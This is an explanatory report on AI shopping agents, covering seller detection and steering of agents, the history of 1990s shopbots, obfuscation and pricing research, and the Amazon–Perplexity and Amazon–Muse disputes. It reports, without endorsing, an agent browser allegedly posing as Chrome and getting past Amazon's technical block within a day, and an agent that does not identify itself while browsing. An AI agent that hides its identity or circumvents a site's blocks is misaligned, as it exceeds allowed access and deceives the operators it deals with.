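# How Sellers and Marketplaces Price to, Steer and Exploit AI Buyer Agents

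## What is an AI buyer agent, and what can a seller see of it?

An AI buyer agent is software that uses a language model to search, compare, bargain or pay on behalf of a person, the user. The user supplies the instructions and the money. The agent provider, the company that makes or runs the software, chooses the model, sets the agent's default behavior and decides when it stops to ask the user. The agent deals with a seller and often a marketplace, a site such as Amazon that lists many sellers' goods and controls their ranking, badges and checkout.

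Programs that compare prices across online shops date from the 1990s. Software that can also make the purchase, on sites that weren't adapted for it, is much newer. OpenAI released its first agent of this kind, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call an agent in this role a "proxy consumer". They note that people cannot write down everything they want from a purchase, so the agent has to fill the gaps and may get them wrong.

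### One purchase, from request to payment

The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the example of a user who asks for wireless headphones under $150. In late 2026, the user could give this task to Muse, Meta's agent, or to one of the Dots, the agents inside OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The user controls the goal, the budget and which accounts the agent may use. Their request leaves out most of what will decide the choice, such as how many dollars longer battery life is worth to them. Muse can fill in some of this from memory, because it keeps details that a user mentioned only once. The rest depends on how the provider built the agent.

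**Search.** Muse runs on a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It opens pages, fills out forms and keeps working after the user closes the app. Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sellers control the descriptions, prices and delivery terms that the agent finds, and a marketplace controls which headphones it finds first.

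**Comparison** happens inside the agent, so sellers can't see it. The user gets the result and, with Muse, a log of what the agent did.

**Bargaining.** Most shops post a price, so there is no bargaining. But Meta advertises Muse as a negotiator for jobs like selling a car or lowering a bill. Hadfield and Koh connect this to an old result in bargaining theory, that a person often does better by sending a delegate who is less eager to reach a deal than they are. A user or provider could in principle set an AI agent's eagerness at will, which they can't do with a human delegate. If everybody sets it low, deals that would have benefited both sides fall through.

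**Approval and payment.** Muse checks with the user before it buys, then pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, which generates a card number for one-time use. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's equivalent works. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card details. The shop keeps control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service.

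The approval screen is the only point where the user sees the price before paying, and it may not last. OpenAI expects people to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The agent's provider may also have a financial stake in the sale. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI takes no cut for now.

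### Web pages, feeds and protocols

An agent can reach the headphones by more than one route, and the route determines what the seller can do to influence it.

An agent that uses a shop's web pages has to deal with much the same things as a person does, including the order of the results, "best-seller" badges, pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes. The shop doesn't need to do anything to make this possible, and it may not notice that an agent is using its site.

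A product feed is a structured file that lists each item's name, price, stock and attributes. The seller uploads it to the agent provider, and the agent can then compare products without visiting the shop. The shop's page layout no longer affects the comparison, though the wording of the entries still does. The seller cannot see the customer until a click or an order arrives.

A checkout protocol is an agreed set of messages through which the agent sends the shop an order, gets back a total with tax and shipping, and submits payment. The shop knows the buyer is an agent because people don't buy this way.

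Web pages still seem to carry most agent orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count of agent orders at the merchants it serves, put the share placed through protocols at 20% in the week of Black Friday. One agent can also switch between routes. PPC Land reported that an inspection of Muse's software found three separate checkout paths. Providers are also still changing their approach. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March had a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

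### How many people use them

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports, from Meta's call with analysts, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Muse reached the UK in November. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a card.

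Dots began on personal accounts as a feature of ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). US subscribers to either plan can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, but this potential audience is far larger than the number of people who let a Dot spend their money.

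Shopping with AI advice is far more common than having an AI make the purchase, and the two are easy to confuse in the statistics. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that traffic from AI sources to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than others did. Adobe counts people clicking on links, so its figures include a person who asks a chatbot about headphones, follows the link and buys them without an agent.

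Counts of actual agent orders are much smaller. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there were so few in 2025. Its average agent order was $218. If Stripe's orders were about that size, $20 million would be roughly 92,000 orders. Even if Muse had placed all of them, each for a different user, fewer than one in a hundred Muse accounts would have ordered.

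Trust is probably part of the reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Agent buying is also new. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called it "a three-month-old technology" and reported that consumers who try it seem to come back.

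The market is concentrated as well as small. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). A seller who works out how Muse chooses products therefore knows how about half of these orders are decided, a much larger share than any one human shopper decides. This concentration could also affect market prices. According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' mistakes cancel out in market prices only if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average to zero, but millions of users with the same agent may well share the same mistakes.

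### What the seller can see

A seller has roughly three ways to recognise an agent that visits its web pages, and some are much more reliable than others.

The simplest signal is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself whenever it requests a page. (The "user agent" here is the browser. The term is decades older than AI agents.) If the provider puts the agent's name in that line, the seller learns the brand, but the string isn't proof because any program can send any string. An agent that drives an ordinary browser sends that browser's usual string by default.

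Signed requests solve the forgery problem. The provider keeps a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent attaches to each request a signature that only the secret key could have produced, and the shop's server checks it against the public key. The seller then knows which provider's agent sent the request, but not which user the agent is acting for. This works only for providers that choose to sign.

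Card networks offer something similar at checkout. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI ties the card credentials to a specific agent and includes agent identification. This identification comes late for a seller who wants to treat agents differently, because the seller has already shown its price by the time the payment arrives.

Without a declaration or a signature, the seller has to guess from behaviour. Requests may come from a data centre instead of a home connection, as one would expect from a cloud-based agent such as Muse. The pointer may jump straight to a button, or forms may fill faster than anyone types. An agent running in the browser on the user's own laptop is harder to spot. The seller can only estimate how likely it is that the buyer is an agent, and will sometimes be wrong. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks websites to make sure they do not block agents inadvertently,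 and it has warned that fraud systems can decline or cancel legitimate agent purchases.

Recognising the agent is separate from recognising the user. If the agent signs in to the user's account with the shop, the seller sees the user's purchase history and saved addresses, as it would if the user had signed in. If the agent buys as a guest, the seller learns a name and a delivery address at checkout. The seller does not see the $150 limit or the list of rival shops unless the agent reveals them in conversation.

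### Why the seller would want to know

A seller can profit from knowing that limit. A buyer's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for the product, and their consumer surplus is what the purchase is worth to them minus the price they pay. Suppose a shop can supply the headphones for $60 a pair and has three possible customers. Ana would pay up to $150, Ben up to $120 and Caro up to $75.

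| Price | Who buys | Shop's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 for everyone | Ana | $90 | $0 |
| $120 for everyone | Ana and Ben | $120 | $30 |
| $75 for everyone | Ana, Ben and Caro | $45 | $120 |
| $150, $120 and $75 | Ana, Ben and Caro | $165 | $0 |

The shop's most profitable single price is $120. At that price, Ana keeps $30 of surplus and Caro doesn't buy. The last row shows price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. The shop's profit rises to $165 and Ana's surplus disappears. Caro gets her headphones, but at a price that leaves her no better off than before. Price discrimination can therefore bring in more buyers while moving the gains to the seller, and the size of each effect depends on how precisely the seller can tell buyers apart.

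Real shops seldom know one person's limit. They can more easily estimate a group's price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in a seller's sales when its price rises by 1%. Suppose the same shop makes 1,000 sales at $120, with a margin of $60 on each. A 1% price rise brings in another $1.20 a pair, or about $1,200 in total. If the elasticity is 2, the shop loses 20 sales at $60 each, which is also $1,200, so $120 is already the best price. If the elasticity is 5, the shop loses 50 sales and $3,000, so it should cut its price. In general, the most profitable price is the cost times e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity, provided that e stays the same as the price changes. With a cost of $60 a pair, that gives $120 when e is 2 and $75 when e is 5.

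Agents won't necessarily get the $75 price. An agent can check a tenth shop with very little effort, and Hadfield and Koh note that easier search can intensify competition. But people who delegate their shopping may be short of time and not very concerned about price. Forter's average order was $218 for agents and $98 for direct purchases. That difference could reflect less concern about price, but it could equally mean that people give agents their bigger purchases.

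A seller who can tell agents from people can change the terms of access, the price or the presentation for agents. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that some shops let agents in and others, including Amazon, block them. A shop could also charge agents for entry. Even if the price stays the same, a seller can change the wording, badges, ranking and layout that the agent takes in, up to and including outright deception. If rivals' pricing software and buyers' agents keep responding to each other, prices may settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers, which economists call tacit collusion.

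## How did sellers treat the first shopping robots?

The shopping robots of the 1990s, or shopbots, were price-comparison programs that queried many online shops at once. Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) put the first well-known one, BargainFinder, online in 1995 without warning the shops it searched. The user typed in a music CD's artist and title, and BargainFinder looked it up in each shop's online catalogue and listed the prices together. The user then bought the CD directly from one of the shops.

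Some shops blocked the shopping robot BargainFinder. Crowston and MacInnes (2001), in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, report that it started with fourteen shops and that several dropped out immediately. When they tried it in 1996, it searched eight shops and returned three prices, from $9.97 to $11.66 before shipping. Three shops were blocking it, and it couldn't get a price from the other two.

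A shop could easily block BargainFinder by telling its server to reject requests from the program's known address. BargainFinder also checked each site's robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may not access, and left if the file barred it. To hinder programs that ignored robots.txt, a shop could keep changing its page layout, limit the number of queries or require a login. Virtual Vineyards, a wine seller, reportedly gave its products unique names so that they could not be compared with other shops' products.

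Jango came from Netbot, a startup founded by two University of Washington professors, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld. Jango began as a browser plug-in that could send queries from each user's own computer, so shops had no single address to block. Netbot later offered it as a server product. Etzioni and Weld had also worked on ShopBot, a research program. In a trial with only seven people, those using ShopBot finished shopping in 13 minutes, while two groups without it took 59 and 112 minutes.

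Crowston and MacInnes explain the blocking with made-up payoffs for two shops that sell the same CD at different prices. If both shops admit the shopbot, the cheap shop gains 2 and the expensive one loses 3. If only the expensive shop blocks it, fewer people find the shopbot useful, so the cheap shop gains only 1 and the expensive one loses only 2. The cheap shop does better by admitting the shopbot whatever its rival does. The expensive shop can expect this, so it blocks the shopbot to limit its loss.

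Crowston and MacInnes predicted that sellers would resist less where products differ, because most sellers would then be the best choice for some buyers. As predicted, insurers, airlines and hotels mostly cooperated, and CD shops mostly didn't. But booksellers and computer shops also cooperated, although they sold the same goods as their competitors. Crowston and MacInnes suggested that different computer shops might be cheapest for different products. However, in their own data, 560 days of prices for nine products, a few sellers tended to have the lowest prices, which is evidence against that explanation.

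Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, point to a purely defensive reason to cooperate, because a shop that stays off a comparison list suffers if its rivals stay on it. They also found that listed shops had other ways to protect their margins.

### How comparison sites came to live on sellers' fees

The comparison sites that lasted tended to have the shops' consent. Retailers entered their own prices into Pricewatch, a search engine for computer parts. BestBookBuys searched 23 booksellers, including Amazon, and earned its money from advertising and booksellers' referral fees. Yahoo! Shopping took a royalty on every sale.

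These payments gave shops and comparison sites a reason to work together, but also gave the sites a reason to favour whoever paid. *Brands Still Matter, Even for Shopbots*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that shopbots missed a lot of merchandise and favoured retailers that paid for a higher ranking.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In April 1999 eBay gave it access to the site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence, but they disagreed about how Bidder's Edge should collect the listings. eBay wanted it to search only when a user requested a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to keep copying the listings into its own database so that searches would be faster and it could alert users when an auction changed.

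After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its queries through proxy servers that hid their source. eBay then sued. In May 2000, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, District Judge Whyte (2000) ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without written permission.

The order relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally used the servers without permission and that this had caused damage. Bidder's Edge argued that anyone could visit the site, but Whyte held that the servers were private property and that eBay could set conditions on their use.

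eBay had a harder time showing damage. Bidder's Edge sent about 100,000 requests a day, but these were only 1% to 1.5% of eBay's total, and eBay had no evidence of lost customers or revenue. Whyte held that taking even a small part of the servers' capacity deprived eBay of that part. Much of the case for the order depended on his prediction that, if he refused it, other companies would start copying the site too, until eBay's system slowed down or failed.

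This was a preliminary order, made before trial, and eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the order turned out to be wrong. Bidder's Edge could still use information it collected by other means. Whyte acknowledged that another federal court in California had dismissed a similar trespass claim two months earlier, ruling that copyright law overrode it.

### Did prices fall to cost?

Many people expected easy search to push prices down to cost. The headphones from the previous section cost a shop $60. If every buyer sees every price and picks the cheapest, a shop charging $100 loses all its customers to one charging $99, which loses them to one charging $98, and so on until the price is about $60.

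Brynjolfsson and Smith (2000), in *Frictionless Commerce?*, tested part of this with books and CDs, which are identical at every retailer. They collected over 8,500 prices from 41 online and conventional retailers over 15 months. Online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on whether the comparison included taxes, shipping and the cost of a shopping trip. But online retailers' prices still differed by an average of 33% for the same book and 25% for the same CD. When Brynjolfsson and Smith gave more weight to retailers with more customers, prices varied less online than offline, because a few well-known retailers dominated the online market.

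An online shop with lower prices doesn't necessarily have thinner margins, since its costs may also be lower. To learn what people bought, one has to look at their choices rather than at posted prices.

*Consumer Decision-making at an Internet Shopbot* (Smith and Brynjolfsson, 2001) followed 20,268 shopbot users over 69 days as they chose among book offers from 33 retailers. The three best-known retailers could charge $1.72 more than the lesser-known ones and still be as likely to be chosen. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's account of the research, 51% of users passed over the cheapest offer. Users would pay 3.1% more for a well-known name and 6.8% more at a shop they had used before. Smith and Brynjolfsson think people took a familiar name as a sign that the book would arrive. The data cover clicks, so some users may not have bought the book.

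Shopbots seem to have had some effect on prices. *The impact of shopbot use on prices and price dispersion* combined book prices with browsing records from August 1999 to July 2001 and found that a 1% increase in shopbot use was associated with a $0.41 fall in prices and a 1.1% fall in dispersion. This is a correlation, and online bookselling was changing in other ways during that period.

### Obfuscation on Pricewatch

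Ellison and Ellison had data on sales and wholesale costs, which the book studies lacked. They recorded Pricewatch's listings for four kinds of computer memory every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. A retailer with two websites gave them its daily sales and costs for low-, medium- and high-quality versions of each kind.

Buyers of the cheapest modules were very sensitive to price. For one common type, the price elasticity was 24.9, so a 1% price rise cut a retailer's sales by roughly a quarter. Most of this effect came from the retailer's position on the list. The twelve cheapest offers were within about $7 of each other, so raising the price by about 60 cents could move a retailer down a place, and dropping from first to seventh cut sales by 83%.

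With an elasticity that high, the pricing rule in the previous section gives a price only about 4% above cost. Sellers avoided such a low markup by making search harder or its results less damaging to them, a practice Ellison and Ellison call obfuscation.

Sellers first used shipping charges to rank higher in price comparisons. Pricewatch originally sorted offers by item price alone, so some sellers listed a module at $1 and added a $40 shipping charge at checkout. Pricewatch responded by requiring sellers to offer basic delivery for no more than $11. Many sellers then charged exactly $11, and one warned that these orders might take two weeks. Pricewatch eventually sorted by the total price including shipping.

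Sellers also made the listed product worse. A module at the top of the list might come with no warranty and a 20% fee for returns. On some sites the advertised price was hard to find, and in a few cases Ellison and Ellison never found it. Other sellers honoured the advertised price only by telephone.

Buyers who clicked on a cheap module then landed on a page that explained why the more expensive ones were better. One shop, Tufshop, preselected several extras, which the buyer had to untick. Its next page offered three-day delivery for an extra $15.91, though this cost Tufshop only about $4 more than basic delivery. A rival that advertised a decent module at a fair price would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers, so it had good reason to copy these tactics.

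The cheap module attracted customers who then bought better ones. When the retailer fell from first to seventh on the list for low-quality memory, its sales of medium-quality memory fell by 66% and of high-quality memory by 51%, even though the list didn't show those products. Ellison and Ellison checked this by comparing the retailer's two websites, which sold identical modules. Among people who bought the better modules, a site's rank for the cheap one affected which of the two sites they chose about as much as the price of the module they were buying, so they evidently hadn't compared all the prices.

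Besides confusion, margins stay up because cutting the price of the bait mostly attracts people who won't pay for an upgrade. When one of the retailer's sites was first on a list for the larger modules, 63% of those it sold were low quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. The extra customers are therefore worth less than the existing ones, so sellers stop cutting sooner and don't compete away their profits on upgrades. Ellison and Ellison estimated how many times larger this should make the markup, measured here as a share of the selling price.

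| Memory type | Markup from elasticity alone | Multiplier | Predicted markup | Actual markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128MB PC100 | 4.2% | 2.0 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 128MB PC133 | 3.6% | 3.5 | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| 256MB PC100 | 6.3% | 1.7 | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| 256MB PC133 | 4.7% | 2.4 | 11.4% | 15.8% |

The retailer made almost nothing on low-quality 128MB modules, and sometimes lost money on them, but made about 16% on medium-quality modules and 27% on high-quality ones. This is good evidence that obfuscation was profitable, though it comes from one retailer in an unusually price-driven market. The effect of list position held up when Ellison and Ellison changed their statistical method, but their estimates of how buyers switched between qualities were much less precise.

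### Why prices stay apart even without tricks

Prices can differ even without obfuscation. *Information Gatekeepers on the Internet and the Competitiveness of Homogeneous Product Markets*, published in 2001 by the economists Michael Baye and John Morgan, models a comparison site that sets its own fees. In the model, shops pay to list a price, and shoppers may have to pay to see the list.

A simplified version has two towns, each with one headphone shop and 100 buyers. Headphones cost the shops $60, and every buyer would pay up to $120. Buyers check the site first and take the cheapest offer there. If neither shop lists headphones there, they pay $120 locally. Without the site, each shop would make a profit of $6,000.

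If listing were free, both shops would list and undercut each other down to $60, leaving no profit from which to pay a fee. Suppose instead that the site charges $3,000 and each shop lists half the time, at random. A shop then has these options:

- It can stay off the site. Half the time its rival does too, and it earns $6,000 from its own town, so on average it makes $3,000.
- It can list at $120. Half the time it has the site to itself and earns $12,000 from both towns. That averages $6,000, or $3,000 after the fee.
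- It can list at $90, the lowest price either shop ever uses, and be sure of selling to all 200 buyers. It earns $6,000, or $3,000 after the fee.

Since all of these earn the same, neither shop has a reason to settle on one, and listed prices keep varying between $90 and $120. If the site earns money only from listings, $3,000 is also its most profitable fee. In Baye and Morgan's full model, the site earns the most when its access fee is low enough for every shopper to use it but its listing fee is high enough that only some shops advertise at any time. Prices then still vary and stay above cost, even though the products are identical and every shopper reads the list.

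In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) explain price dispersion differently, by assuming that some buyers don't compare prices. They simulated five sellers and 1,000 buyers, of whom 75% used a shopbot to find the lowest price and 25% picked a seller at random. The sellers used pricebots, programs that set prices automatically. One kind chose the price that would earn the most if no rival reacted.

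Their numbers translate neatly into headphones that cost $60 and are worth $120 to everyone. Out of every 100 buyers, 75 go to the cheapest shop and the other 25 split evenly, five to each shop. The cheapest shop therefore gets 80 customers and each of the others gets five. If shops undercut by $1 at a time, one cycle goes like this:

| Lowest price | Profit of the cheapest shop | What happens next |
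|---|---|---|
| $120, at all five shops | $1,200 each | One shop cuts to $119 |
| $119 | $4,720 | Another cuts to $118 |
| $90 | $2,400 | Another cuts to $89 |
| $64 | $320 | Another would earn $240 at $63 but $300 at $120, so it goes back to $120 |
| $64, with the other four at $120 | $320 | The cheapest shop raises its price to $119 and earns $4,720 |

The cycle then starts again once the price falls to $63.75, where 80 customers bring in the same $300 profit as five customers paying $120. With more shopbot users, this floor falls, and so does the average price. Even with these price wars, the simulated sellers earned about $620 each per 100 buyers on this scale, about twice what they would have earned by choosing prices at random in proportions derived from game theory.

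A simpler pricebot did even better. It used no information about buyers or rivals, and kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed. The prices of five such pricebots drifted up to nearly $120, and each earned about $1,000. More recent work also studies learning algorithms that sustain high prices.

### When the shopper is a language model

Ellison and Ellison attribute the success of the low-priced bait on Pricewatch to a limit of the search engine, which couldn't take a request for a decent module with reasonable shipping, returns and warranty. An AI buyer agent can take that request. It can also read the return policy, add up the shipping, untick the extras and look beyond the first page of results. *Search and Product Differentiation at an Internet Shopbot* (Brynjolfsson, Dick and Smith, 2004) estimates the benefit of looking at the lower screens at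 $2.24 for the median shopbot user. That is a small reward for a person's time but probably enough to justify having an agent do it. Tactics that rely on wasting the buyer's time should therefore work less well, provided that agents do this checking.

Profitable upgrades may last longer. In Ellison and Ellison's model, they can be profitable even when no one is fooled, because it takes effort to find out what the next shop charges for its better product. An agent could collect all those prices before choosing, unless shops reveal them only late in the checkout.

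The mix of buyers that Greenwald and Kephart assumed still exists, and agents are so far a tiny part of it. If agents made up one buyer in 2,000 and were the only buyers who compared prices, the floor in the headphone example would be $119.85. Intermediaries also still set fees, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

Greenwald and Kephart also wrote that websites disliked software agents because advertisements had no influence on them. That was a reasonable claim about programs that only extracted prices, but sellers could still fool them. In 2001 Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo! Shopping for computer memory and found that the five cheapest offers came from merchants who had got the search engine to read their price as zero. A language model also reads the product description, reviews and brand name, so sellers have many more ways to influence it.

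Expensive shops still have a reason to block agents that compare prices, but server load is a weaker argument for Amazon in its disputes with agent makers than it was for eBay. An agent that opens a few pages because its user asked for headphones is doing roughly what eBay was willing to let Bidder's Edge do.

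## Can a shop refuse AI agents or charge them for entry?

In the United States, a shop may refuse AI agents, but it can't always use hacking laws to enforce the refusal. The best guide to the law so far is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a Comet user has signed in to Amazon, the Assistant can search for headphones, compare them and order a pair through the user's account.

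### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon spotted the Assistant in its store in early August 2025. In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had tried to hide the Assistant by passing Comet off as Google Chrome, and had refused to make it act openly. According to PPC Land's account of the later complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, and sued in November.

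Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also said that users' login details stayed on their own computers, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A company suing under the CFAA has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The users had let the Assistant into their accounts, so much of the case depended on whether the Assistant also needed Amazon's permission.

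On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found that Perplexity's AI shopping agent had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by accessing Amazon. She granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial, because Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

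On 4 August 2026, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Their opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, turned on the word "access". The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read this as a person or a company. They treated the Assistant as a tool, which left them to decide whether Perplexity or the user was accessing Amazon with it. The answer depended on how Comet handles a page:

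1. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests the page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges took much of this description from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and four other organisations. They concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself put Perplexity inside Amazon's servers. California's law may define access more broadly, but the claim under it failed for the same reason.

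Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court held a social media aggregator liable for continuing to access Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop. The judges thought the cases differed because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers.

The judges also worried about those users, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and Amazon's reading might have made criminals of people who let an agent shop for them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges therefore drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon,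 Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The decision covers only the meaning of "access" on the facts of this case. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which eBay used successfully against Bidder's Edge. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and a shop has little to gain from suing its own customers.

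An agent provider that does more than Perplexity did might also count as accessing the site. In comments published with McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. On Goldman's reading, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Muse could raise the same problem for Meta, because its requests come from Meta's cloud computers rather than the user's machine.

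Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). Amazon asked for the full court to hear the case and called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

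Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon's complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers were doing. The accusation could matter a good deal because the court's reasoning may no longer fit the facts if the servers do more than exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's browser.

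### Amazon blocks Muse, and Shopify lets it in

The appeals court's decision does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon lost an injunction, but it can still block an agent by technical means. It asked Meta to take its store out of Muse, and after Meta declined, Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

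In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) summed up Amazon's concerns as security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Meta never told it that Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it scrapes data from customers' accounts. Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so people see products that aren't based on their shopping history.

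Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that these details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true. A language model that can't see a password can't be tricked into revealing it, but the password is still stored on a system that Amazon doesn't control.

The dispute is probably about more than transparency, because Amazon wants agents to do more than identify themselves. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that agents should also respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate", and compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines. If Muse identified itself, Amazon could still turn it away, and would find it easier to do so.

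The comparison with delivery apps leaves out the customer's existing relationship with the shop. A Muse user may already have an Amazon account and be free to buy anything in the store. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economics paper on this conflict, therefore distinguishes an agent working inside a user's account from an outside app or merchant seeking access to the platform. In the first case, the issue is whether users can choose how to exercise rights they already have. *Delegation Rights* accepts that a platform may have good reasons to restrict automation, such as preventing fraud, protecting privacy and managing system load. But a ban on every agent, even those users have authorised, may also protect the platform from a new intermediary between it and its customers.

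Amazon has advertising revenue to protect, which its annual report for 2024 put at $56 billion. Advertisers pay to reach people, who may make unplanned purchases. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools. Rufus recommends products and manages the user's cart, and Buy For Me lets people shop other brands from within Amazon's app. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was stifling competition to promote these tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon's complaint about lost personalisation also fits these commercial interests, because the pages that use a customer's history are also good places to sell things.

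Meta plans to take a fee on sales that Muse helps complete. It would also learn what people buy, which is valuable to a company that relies on advertising revenue.

Shopify let Muse in. It supplies the software for many merchants' own online shops and earns money from subscriptions and payment processing, so it has much less reason than Amazon to care whether a person or an agent viewed the page before the sale. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects a wider split between companies like Shopify and retailers that sell their shoppers' attention. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that eBay has changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents" and that Amazon has repeatedly updated its robots.txt file to bar AI crawlers and agents.

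### How often do shops turn agents away?

These disputes involve a few very large companies. To find out what other shops do, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent automated visitors to real merchants' websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports whether an agent could get in, whether it could tell from the published terms if an offer met the buyer's requirements, and whether anyone could later prove what the terms had been.

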